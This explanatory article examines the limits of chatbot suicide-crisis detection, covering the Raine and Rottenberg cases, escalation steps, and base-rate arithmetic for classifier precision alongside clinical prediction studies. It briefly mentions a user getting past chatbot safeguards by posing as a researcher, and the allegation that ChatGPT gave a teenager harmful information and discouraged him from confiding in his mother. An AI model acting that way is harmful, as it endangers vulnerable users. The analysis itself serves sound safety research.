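# How far crisis detection in chatbots can go when crises are rare

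## What does a crisis detector in a chatbot look for, and what happens when it fires?

Crisis detection in chatbots relies on a crisis classifier, a model that reads a conversation and decides whether it shows signs that the user may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. When the classifier fires, the company's system may show a helpline number, change the chatbot's reply, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or alert a relative. Search engines have shown crisis numbers beside certain queries for more than a decade. Chatbots pose a harder problem because people talk to them at length, come back day after day, and sometimes tell them things they have told nobody else.

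Many people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for health care, although companies do not market them that way. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (NPR, 2026) cites research in *JAMA Pediatrics* which found that as many as one in five teenagers and young adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Most of these conversations have nothing to do with suicide, but some do. Two deaths in early 2025 made the public much more aware of what such conversations can contain.

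### Two deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. Over the next few months he wrote to it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, for wrongful death, negligence and defective design.

Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes a detector at work in unusual detail. The parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image their son sent. They write that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. An image he uploaded in his last hours scored 0%. According to the parents, the system never stopped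 a conversation, although OpenAI could have stopped one or sent it to a human reviewer. They also allege that the chatbot gave their son harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

OpenAI disputes this account. It told the court that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on a petition for coordination, lists the suit among a group of ChatGPT product liability cases. Families were still pressing such claims in San Francisco in December 2026, according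 to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Eight state attorneys general had filed their own suits that October, alleging a wider range of violations (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025 in Ithaca, New York. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had instructed the chatbot to act as a therapist called Harry. WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple* reports that she also told it not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. ChatGPT still recommended professional help and 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline that anyone in the United States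 can call or text. It is unclear whether she contacted 988. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would probably have known more about her distress.

If the Raines' figures are right, the software flagged their son's messages hundreds of times. Rottenberg told the chatbot she was having suicidal thoughts, and it responded to what she said about them. No human being heard about it in time in either case. These two deaths alone can't show whether a company should contact someone whenever its detector fires, because relatives and lawyers went through the conversations only after someone had died. Judging how useful a flag is also requires a count of the flagged users who did not die, which individual cases can't provide.

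### Three meanings of "at risk"

The phrase "at risk" causes much confusion about detectors because it can mean a crisis expressed in words, a present danger to life, or a later suicide attempt or death. Each meaning needs its own standard for deciding whether a detector was right.

An expressed crisis is risk that a user states or implies in the conversation. It includes suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguish explicit statements of ideation from implicit signs, such as a user's remark that she has become a burden or feels cut off from other people. Clinicians read and label the transcript, and the classifier is counted as right when it agrees with them. But clinicians can disagree about an ambiguous message, and a novelist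 or a bereaved friend may use the same words as someone in crisis. Someone in crisis may also sound as if they are not. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was actively suicidal when he got past a chatbot's safeguards by posing as a student doing research. A clinician who saw only those messages might have mislabelled them too.

Whether someone is in present danger depends on their state now, and determining that takes a clinical assessment. Clinicians often structure the assessment around the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives them a common language for how severe the risk is. They weigh the answers against the person's history and circumstances. Saltz and Leibowicz write that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators, and most AI systems have no access to that history. Other information comes out only when somebody asks.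 The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, said she would have asked what the thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before it. An assessment also goes out of date quickly. Risk ranges from self-injury without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to active ideation, planning, intent, preparation and an attempt, and a person can move in either direction within a single conversation.

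A later attempt or death is one that occurs within a stated period, such as a month or a year. The correct answer comes from hospital or death records, though an attempt that never brings the person to a hospital may leave no record. Most people whom clinicians consider at high risk do not die by suicide. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, estimated that three or four in every hundred do over the next couple of years.

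The same flag can be correct by one of these standards and a false alarm by another. Suppose a woman writes that she has wished for weeks to be dead. She has no plan, she sees a doctor, and she lives to old age. A flag on her message correctly detects an expressed crisis, but it is doubtful as a claim that her life was in immediate danger and wrong as a prediction of suicide. Conversely, a man who hides his intentions behind questions about homework may be in grave danger without expressing a crisis.

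The distinction also applies to the scores in the Raine complaint, which the parents describe as confidence that a message contained self-harm content. A score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that the writer is in danger, let alone that he will die.

### From a score to a step

Most systems follow the same sequence. Software passes some text to the classifier, which returns a score, often between 0 and 1. The more the text resembles examples that people have labelled as crises, the higher the score. If the score is above a threshold the company has chosen, the software triggers an action. A company can set several thresholds, with a mild action at a low score and a stronger one at a high score.

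How much text the classifier sees matters. It may score one message, a whole conversation, or everything a user has written over months. According to the Raines, the final image scored zero even after months of flagged messages, which illustrates the danger of scoring items one by one. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of what they scored.

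A chatbot can also recognize a crisis without a separate detector. OpenAI trains ChatGPT itself to respond to suicidal statements with supportive language and a referral, so the model that writes the reply also does part of the detecting. This lets the reply draw on the whole conversation, but it produces no score to check against a threshold.

The steps themselves form a ladder. Everything beyond an ordinary reply counts as escalation.

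1. The chatbot changes its reply. It acknowledges the distress, withholds dangerous information and suggests where to find help.
2. A banner appears with the number of a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom.
3. The system blocks a reply or ends the conversation.
4. A human reviewer employed by the company reads the conversation.
5. The company alerts a relative, or another person whom the user has named in advance.
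6. Someone calls the emergency services, and police officers may come to the user's door.

These steps are only roughly ordered by severity. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that cutting off a conversation can amount to abandoning a person in crisis, so a user might find the third step worse than the fourth. Still, the consequences generally grow with each step. Through the third, no one but the user needs to learn that the detector fired. Human review lets a stranger read a private conversation. With an alert, someone in the user's life finds out, and the user cannot take that back. A police visit can end in involuntary hospitalization.

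Companies have mostly kept to the less drastic responses. In August 2025, OpenAI was willing to report imminent threats against other people to the police, but it did not refer self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police. A chatbot can still indirectly cause a police visit by sending someone to a helpline, whose staff may call the police if they judge the danger to be imminent.

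### Counting right and wrong alarms

How strongly a company should respond when its detector fires depends partly on how often the detector is right, which can mean several things. To distinguish these meanings, suppose that experts read everything 1,000 users wrote in one week and found that 50 of them had expressed a crisis. A classifier has scored the same users.

| | Crisis expressed | No crisis expressed | Total |
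|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of a population that has the condition in question. Here it is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. A base rate is specific to a population and period, and the rate for messages will differ from the rate for users.

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real cases that a classifier flags. The classifier caught 40 of 50, so its sensitivity is 80%. The ten it missed are false negatives. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a classifier leaves unflagged. The classifier left 855 of 950 unflagged, so its specificity is 90%. The other 95 are false positives, or false alarms.

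The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are real. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%. PPV is easily confused with sensitivity, which counts the same 40 people but as a share of everyone in crisis. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation needs the PPV, and in this example about seven in ten flags are false.

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the classifier flags users in crisis divided by the rate at which it flags other users. The classifier flags 80% of users in crisis and 10% of the rest, so the ratio is eight.

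Accuracy, the share of all users the classifier sorted correctly, is much less useful. In the table it is 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A detector that never fired would be more accurate, because it would be right about 950 users, but it would miss every crisis. The Raines cite OpenAI documentation that gives its moderation tool's accuracy on self-harm content as up to 99.8%. Readers can't tell from this figure how many cases the tool misses or how many of its alarms are false.

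Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for another. If the company lowers it so that weaker signs trigger a flag, the classifier might catch 48 of the 50 users in crisis but raise 190 false alarms, and the PPV would fall to about 20%. If the company raises the threshold, false alarms might drop to 19 and the PPV rise to 57%, but the classifier would miss 25 of the 50 users in crisis. Only a better classifier, or better information for it to work on, can reduce both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was tuning its thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should. Such tuning does reduce missed cases, but it normally produces more false alarms.

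All these figures measure how well the detector judges what users write. The same 135 flags would be far less accurate if judged against later deaths. Even if all 40 correctly flagged users belonged to Litman's high-risk group, only one or two of them would die by suicide over the next couple of years, and the table doesn't show which ones.

Whether 95 false alarms are too many depends on what each one sets off. Showing a helpline number to 95 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but sending the police to them would be far more serious. Each step has an action threshold, the probability of real danger above which it does more good than harm, and that threshold is far higher for a police visit than for a helpline number. A detector's score measures how closely a user's words resemble those of people whom experts judged to be in crisis. Designers have to decide which steps this kind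 of evidence can justify.

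## Why does rarity make most alarms false?

To apply an action threshold, a company must know how probable a crisis is once its detector has fired. Sensitivity and specificity describe how often the detector fires among people whose condition is already known, so they don't give that probability by themselves. To calculate it with Bayes' rule, the company also needs the base rate.

### From the flag back to the person

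Flags come from two groups. People in crisis contribute the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. Everyone else contributes the rest of the population multiplied by the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The PPV is the first group's share of the total:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

For the 1,000 imaginary users, the first group contributes 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the second 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, which gives the same PPV of about 30% as counting did. If the classifier stays the same but only one user in 2,000 is in crisis, the first group's contribution falls to 0.0004, the second's rises slightly to 0.09995, and the PPV falls to 0.4%. The number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly everyone was already a non-case, but there are far fewer real cases to find.

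The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of cases for each non-case:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these by the imaginary classifier's likelihood ratio of eight gives odds of 8 to 19, which is about 30% again. The base-rate odds describe the population and the likelihood ratio describes the classifier, so the formula shows how high the likelihood ratio must be for an alarm to reach a given probability of being true.

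Psychologists worked this out in the 1950s. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, explained how rarity limits the prediction of suicide and pointed out that the same limits apply to any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, extended the argument to psychological tests in general. They held that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that authors almost never reported base rates, so readers could seldom tell whether a published test met this standard. Their colleagues also tended to mistake a test's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993).

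The baseline to beat for a rare condition is a detector that never fires. A working detector makes fewer errors than this baseline only if more than half of its alarms are real, because each real alarm removes one error and each false alarm adds one. This comparison counts a missed crisis as no worse than a false alarm, which few people would accept, but 50% is still a convenient benchmark.

### How rare crises are on ChatGPT

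OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 per million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Because the estimates use different units and criteria, neither can be converted into the other. Both cover only crises that users express, and OpenAI warned that the figures might change materially as its definitions and methods developed.

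In a footnote to the same post, OpenAI acknowledged the problem that Rosen described. It wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If such a test found every sick person and cleared 99.9% of the healthy, it would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

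Suicide deaths are even rarer. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) repeats a calculation by the psychologist Craig Bryan for a hypothetical, nearly perfect screening scale with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a group where 20% of people die by suicide, 96% of the scale's positive results would be correct, but in the United States as a whole, with 13 suicides per 100,000 people, only 1.3% of them would be correct.

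The table shows the likelihood ratio a detector needs at several base rates. The 1% row comes from *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021), and the other rows use the same formula.

| Base rate | For a PPV of 10% | For a PPV of 25% | For a PPV of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the imaginary users) | 2.1 | 6.3 | 19 |
| 1% | 11 | 33 | 99 |
| 0.15% (ChatGPT users in a week) | 74 | 222 | 666 |
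| 0.05% (ChatGPT messages) | 222 | 666 | 1,999 |
| 0.013% (US suicide rate in Bryan's example) | 855 | 2,564 | 7,691 |

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025) found likelihood ratios of 6 to 10 for algorithms that predict later suicidal behavior. Ratios of that size give a PPV of roughly 25% to 35% in the first row and below 10% in all the others. A classifier that only has to recognize what someone has written can do much better, but its task is easier than prediction.

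Base rates also fall as the prediction period gets shorter. Teismann and colleagues modeled predictions of suicide among patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. They calculated that there would be about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day, because so few deaths fall on any one day. They kept sensitivity and specificity the same for every period. A detector might avoid some of these false positives if it picked up something that appears only shortly before an attempt, such as a statement about that night. But a claim that a user is in danger today needs much stronger evidence than a claim that they will be in danger at some point this year.

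### One filter, worked through

Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, has built a filter to detect mental health crises in text messages. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested it on 1,800 messages that language models had written for the test. Half expressed a crisis, such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis or abuse. The other half were about health matters such as appointments, insurance and diet. Two clinicians labeled all 1,800.

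The filter first decides whether a message expresses any crisis, then decides which kind. Together, the two stages caught 119 of 126 suicidal messages (94.4% sensitivity) and raised 17 false suicide alarms (99.0% specificity), so seven of every eight suicide flags were right (87.5% PPV).

Those 126 messages made up 7% of the test set, which is 140 times OpenAI's estimate for messages. Suppose that a filter with the same sensitivity and specificity read a million messages of which 0.05% showed signs of suicidal ideation or intent:

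- 500 messages are real cases. The filter flags 472 of them and misses 28.
- 999,500 messages are not. The filter wrongly flags 1.0% of them, or 9,995.
- Of the 10,467 flags, 472 are real, so the PPV is about 4.5%.

There are about 21 false alarms for each real one. The likelihood ratio is 0.944 ÷ 0.010, or about 94, and multiplying it by the odds before a flag, 1 to 1,999, gives odds of about 1 to 21 afterward. At a base rate of 0.15%, the PPV would be about 12%. The 12% figure assumes a detector that judges each user once a week with the same accuracy, whereas the Verily filter judges single messages.

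Nelson and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide. With those figures, the PPV would be about 2% at a base rate of 0.05% and about 6% at 0.15%. However, the figures describe only the second stage, which was tested on the 898 messages that the first stage had flagged as crises. Both specificities are based on the same 17 false alarms, which are 2.2% of the roughly 775 flagged messages that were not about suicide (a specificity of 97.8%) and 1.0% of all 1,674 such messages in the test set (99.0%). The specificity is higher on the full test set because the extra messages added no false alarms, but most of them were routine questions that no competent filter would take for a suicidal crisis.

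At a base rate of 0.05%, a filter with 94.4% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.95% for half of its alarms to be real. It could wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 unaffected messages, whereas the Verily filter flagged one in 100. At a base rate of 0.15%, it would need a specificity of about 99.86%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because in a million messages at the 0.05% rate it would add 28 real cases to the 472 already caught and leave all 9,995 false alarms in place.

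A company can achieve very high specificity if it accepts many missed cases. On the same 1,800 messages, OpenAI's moderation model raised one false alarm on the 900 messages that expressed no crisis, a specificity of 99.9%. But it caught only 41.9% of the messages that expressed one. Even so, its PPV for any crisis would be about 17% at a base rate of 0.05%.

### Testing every message

These calculations treat each message or user as a single test, but many systems score every message, so each user has many chances to set off a false alarm. If errors on different messages are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless messages is 1 − specificity<sup>*n*</sup>. A user who sends 200 harmless messages has an 18% chance of being flagged at 99.9% specificity and an 87% chance at 99.0%.

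False alarms accumulate as people send more messages, which can undo most of the benefit of an excellent classifier. Suppose that a million people each send 20 messages in a week, that 1,500 of them express a crisis, and that the detector flags all 1,500. With 99.9% specificity per message, it also flags nearly 20,000 other people, so only about 7% of flagged users have expressed a crisis. If everyone sends 200 messages, it flags about 181,000 others, and that share drops below 1%.

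False alarms build up in the same way in cancer screening. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) analyzed almost three million mammograms from about 900,000 women. Depending on the type of scan, 6.8% or 8.2% of annual mammograms led doctors to call back a woman who did not have cancer. They estimated that after ten years of annual screening, 50% or 56% of women would have had at least one such recall. The formula for independent errors predicts 51% and 57%.

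Errors in chat are probably less independent than that. A novelist working on a story about suicide may trigger a detector 40 times in an evening, while someone who only asks for recipes never does. When false alarms cluster like this, they affect fewer people, but affect them repeatedly. Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) deployed a filter for banned topics, described in *FLAME*, and found that the share of sessions with a false alarm was only about 1.8 times the rate per message. If errors were independent, it would be nearly five times the rate per message for a chat of five messages.

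Long conversations attract more false flags than short ones. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, faced this problem when it used classifiers to look for emotional cues such as loneliness. It usually counted a whole conversation as positive if any one message triggered the classifier, which biased the results against people who wrote a lot. As a check, the researchers calculated how often a random sample of a fixed number of messages from the conversation would include a flagged one. That adjustment suits a study of general patterns but would be dangerous in a crisis detector, because a single sincere statement of intent among 500 messages would count for almost nothing.

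### Counting crises with an imperfect classifier

A base rate has to come from somewhere, and at the scale of ChatGPT nobody can read enough messages to count crises by hand. Companies can use a classifier to do the counting, but its false alarms then enter the estimate. The share of messages it flags is

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate is 0.05%, a filter with the Verily figures will flag 1.05% of messages. Anyone who took that for the prevalence would overstate it 21 times. Rearranging the equation gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

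true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction recovers the true prevalence of 0.05% exactly if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right. Suppose the company believes the specificity is 99.1% when it is 99.0%. The formula then returns 0.16%, about three times the truth. If the company believes it is 98.9%, the formula returns a negative prevalence. The Verily test is too imprecise to distinguish these values, since its 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from 98.4% to 99.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The Verily filter's sum is well above 1, but its corrected estimate is still unreliable because a small error in the specificity is large compared with a prevalence of 0.05%.

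Pinterest faces the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of views go to such content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Missed cases distort the estimate much less, so the researchers tune their labeling model mainly to avoid false positives. They also estimate the model's error rates on samples drawn the same way as the content they are measuring, because correcting the estimate with error rates from a convenient test set could make it less accurate.

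OpenAI did not publish error rates for its estimates, so outsiders can't apply the correction to them. If 0.05% is the share of messages that a classifier flagged, its false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%, because false alarms alone would have exceeded that share. That rate would be at most about one-twentieth of the Verily filter's rate in its test. If OpenAI instead corrected a larger count or checked flagged messages a second time, the estimate's accuracy depends on how well it did that. The estimate would be too low if crises went undetected and too high if false alarms remained. The estimates are good evidence that expressed crises make up a small fraction of 1% of messages, but calculations that treat 0.05% as exact are only illustrations.

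### Why accuracy itself is hard to measure

Rarity also makes a detector's sensitivity hard to measure, because researchers need real cases to test it on. At a base rate of 0.05%, they would have to draw 200,000 messages at random to expect 100 real cases, and clinicians would have to read every message. Even at a base rate of 1%, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of the mental health chatbot Ash, found only six cases in 600 random sessions. An automated judge flagged all six, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%.

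Unaffected messages are plentiful, but demonstrating 99.95% specificity requires thousands of them. By a common rule of thumb, if a classifier raises no false alarms in *n* unaffected messages, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3 divided by *n*. Demonstrating 99.95% specificity therefore requires about 6,000 unaffected messages with no false alarms. A set of 1,800 is too small, even if the classifier makes no errors on it.

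Researchers usually respond by filling the test set with crises, as Nelson and colleagues did. This gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity for the kinds of messages in the set. But the PPV from such a test is a poor guide to the PPV in ordinary use, and the test cases may be easier to detect than real ones. In the Verily set, about 91% of the crisis messages expressed the risk directly.

Researchers studying later attempts and deaths can't write the cases themselves and have to wait for them to happen. Fanshawe and Fazel call the result a "double whammy". The first problem is sample size. Suppose that half of a population has some risk factor, that 1% of the people without it go on to have the outcome, and that the factor doubles the risk. A study needs more than 5,000 people to detect this difference reliably, and more than 14,000 if only a tenth of the population has the factor. Models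 that combine many factors need far more people. A common rule is to have at least ten outcomes per factor, but one American study examined 2,978 factors with 222 suicidal events.

The second problem is low PPV, which remains even when the sample is large enough. More data gives a more precise estimate of a predictor's strength but doesn't make the predictor stronger. Fanshawe and Fazel doubt that any tool will reach the likelihood ratios needed for a PPV of 50% for suicide, and they recommend using prediction tools only as an aid to clinical judgment. They also argue that raising a person's estimated risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% can be informative when a clinician considers it alongside all the other information.

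### What the arithmetic leaves open

Bayes' rule gives the PPV for a given sensitivity, specificity and base rate, but it doesn't limit how good a detector can become. For an expressed crisis, much of the evidence is in the conversation, so better models and more context could bring specificity closer to 99.95%. But a later death also depends on events that haven't happened when the person writes, so even a better model couldn't detect them in the text.

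A classifier's specificity also depends on the messages it is tested on. Nelson and colleagues tried the Verily filter on a second set of 794 human-written messages, chosen from material about suicide and self-harm. Its specificity for any crisis fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. They calculated that this would reduce the PPV from 38% to 3.4% at a base rate of 0.5%. The harmless messages in the second set were much closer in subject to real crises, which makes false alarms more likely. Most messages to a general chatbot have nothing to do with mental health, so the filter might do better there than on either test set. But it might also misclassify song lyrics, crime fiction and jokes, which neither set was designed to represent. The PPV of 4.5% therefore can't be used to predict how the filter would perform on ChatGPT.

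A second test can raise the PPV considerably. After one flag from a filter with a likelihood ratio of 94, the odds of a real crisis were about 1 to 21. If another test had the same ratio and made independent errors, a second flag would raise the odds to more than 4 to 1, a PPV of about 82%. Requiring both flags would lower sensitivity from 94% to 89%.

But two tests that read the same words are likely to make the same mistakes. If the second test also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the PPV would rise only from 4.5% to about 8%. Running the same classifier again would add almost nothing. A second test helps most when it adds new information, for instance by asking the user a direct question or having a trained person read the whole conversation. However, people can review only a limited number of flags.

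Someone flagged in error may still be at risk. In *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) trained a model on a 1992 survey of Norwegian adolescents to identify those who had already attempted suicide. Among adolescents who had reported no attempt, those the model flagged were three to seven times as likely as those it did not flag to report a first attempt two years later. The ratio was highest when the threshold for a flag was strictest. The model used a long questionnaire about mood, family, school and personality, so the result may not carry over to a classifier that reads chats. Most of the wrongly flagged adolescents had still not made an attempt, since only 156 adolescents in the whole survey reported a first attempt in 1994.

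## How well have clinicians and questionnaires predicted suicide?

Clinicians have better information than chatbots for predicting suicide because they can examine a patient, read the medical record and ask direct questions. The studies in this section compare clinicians' predictions with later suicide attempts and deaths.

### Pokorny's 4,800 patients

The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny carried out the best-known test at a Veterans Administration hospital in Houston. Pokorny (1983), in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, enrolled 4,800 people admitted one after another to the psychiatric wards. His team rated them on a wide range of instruments, including most of those that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, give the results after five years:

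| | Died by suicide | Did not die by suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

Patients labelled high-risk died by suicide at about four times the rate of the others. But 96.3% of the high-risk labels were false alarms, and more than half of the deaths occurred in the lower-risk group. The sensitivity was 45%, the specificity 84% and the likelihood ratio about 2.7.

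Pokorny had expected to miss some deaths, because patients sometimes hide their plans and their circumstances change. He would have welcomed a test that found only half of the future suicides, provided it raised no false alarms. Many items correlated with later suicide, but every method he tried for identifying individuals failed, whether it used single items, combined scores or statistical formulas. He concluded that it was not feasible to identify which people would die by suicide.

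Later studies of the same kind did no better. Nielssen and colleagues describe one that followed 1,906 patients with mood disorders, in which none of the 46 who died by suicide was in the high-risk group.

### Fifty years of studies

Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, pooled 365 studies that followed people over time, with 3,428 estimates of how well some factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for all three outcomes and had not improved in 50 years. Five broad categories, including past self-harm and stressful life events, made up nearly 80% of what researchers had tested.

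In a summary for clinicians, Franklin and Ribeiro put random guessing at 50% accuracy and the best single factors at not much more than 60%. They use "accuracy" to mean how well a factor separates people who go on to have the outcome from people who don't, not the share of people it classifies correctly.

Clinicians usually consider several factors at once, so a single factor is a weak test of what they do. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) therefore included only studies that had combined at least two factors to define a high-risk group. The 37 studies covered 315,309 patients, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The pooled specificity was 79% and the sensitivity 56%, meaning that nearly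 half of the patients who died by suicide had been in the lower-risk groups. Teismann and colleagues used the same two values to model predictions over a year and a single day.

Researchers in this field usually report an odds ratio, the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the other group. Large and colleagues calculated a pooled odds ratio of 4.8, which makes the prediction seem stronger than it is. The corresponding likelihood ratio is about 2.7 (0.56 ÷ 0.21), far below the 99 needed for a PPV of 50% at a base rate of 1%.

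The odds ratio was 4.9 in studies published before 2000 and 4.6 in later ones. Both may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published. When they corrected for this, the pooled odds ratio fell to 3.2.

### Questionnaires and clinical judgment

The Swedish agency that evaluates health care methods commissioned the review *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017). The reviewers set a standard of more than 80% sensitivity and more than 50% specificity, which they considered lenient. They excluded 14 of 35 studies for a high risk of bias. The remaining 21 covered 15 instruments, none of which met the standard.

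The table gives some of their results. The likelihood ratios follow from the other two figures.

| Instrument | Patients | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck Hopelessness Scale | Depression or anxiety | Suicide | 89% | 42% | 1.5 |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation, current thoughts | Depression or anxiety | Suicide | 53% | 83% | 3.1 |
| Scale for Suicide Ideation, worst point | Depression or anxiety | Suicide | 80% | 78% | 3.6 |
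| PHQ-9, suicide question | Depression or anxiety | Suicide | 80% | 70% | 2.7 |
| ReACT Self-Harm Rule | After self-harm | Suicide | 90% | 17% | 1.1 |
| Manchester Self-Harm Rule | After self-harm | Suicide attempt | 97% | 20% | 1.2 |
| SAD PERSONS Scale | Psychiatric emergencies | Suicide attempt | 15% | 97% | 5.0 |

The most sensitive instruments also flag most of the patients who do not die by suicide. *Relationship Between Hopelessness and Ultimate Suicide*, an early study of the Beck Hopelessness Scale, found that high scores identified 16 of the 17 people who died by suicide among 1,958 outpatients. But across the four studies that Runeson and colleagues pooled, the scale also flagged 58% of the patients who did not die by suicide.

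Two instruments came close to the standard. The worst-point version of the Scale for Suicide Ideation and the suicide question in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, each had an estimated sensitivity of 80%. These estimates are based on only 30 and 46 deaths, respectively, so the true figures could be as low as 61% and 66%.

The PHQ-9 question is the nearest equivalent to a chatbot user's statement, because it asks patients directly about thoughts of death or self-harm. In a study of 84,418 primary care patients, the question's sensitivity and specificity imply that it flagged about 37 of the 46 people who died by suicide and about 25,000 others. The flagged patients had disclosed thoughts that deserved attention, but very few of them died by suicide in the period studied.

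Many clinicians use the Columbia scale to structure an assessment, but there was too little evidence to judge how well it predicts. The reviewers searched for studies up to the end of 2014 and found only one acceptable test of its predictions, with 124 adolescents.

Clinicians working without a questionnaire or scale have a similar record. Woodford, Spittal and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, collected 22,499 predictions, mostly from emergency departments, about whether a patient would harm themselves again or attempt suicide. Follow-up ranged from one month to two years. The clinicians' sensitivity was 31%, their specificity 85% and their PPV 22%. About 14% of all the predictions concerned patients who went on to do so, so patients judged high-risk were only modestly more likely to than patients overall (22% versus 14%).

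In *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021) calculated an odds ratio of 4.7 for clinical judgment in predicting suicide deaths. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2.1 to 10.9, but it is almost the same as Large and colleagues' figure for combinations of risk factors.

### Why the results barely change

Rarity explains most of the false alarms. If Pokorny had placed all 67 patients who died in his high-risk group of 803, 92% of his high-risk labels would still have been false. But rarity doesn't explain the missed deaths, because sensitivity doesn't depend on the base rate. The clinicians in Woodford and colleagues' review were predicting an outcome much more common than suicide, and they still missed about two-thirds of the cases.

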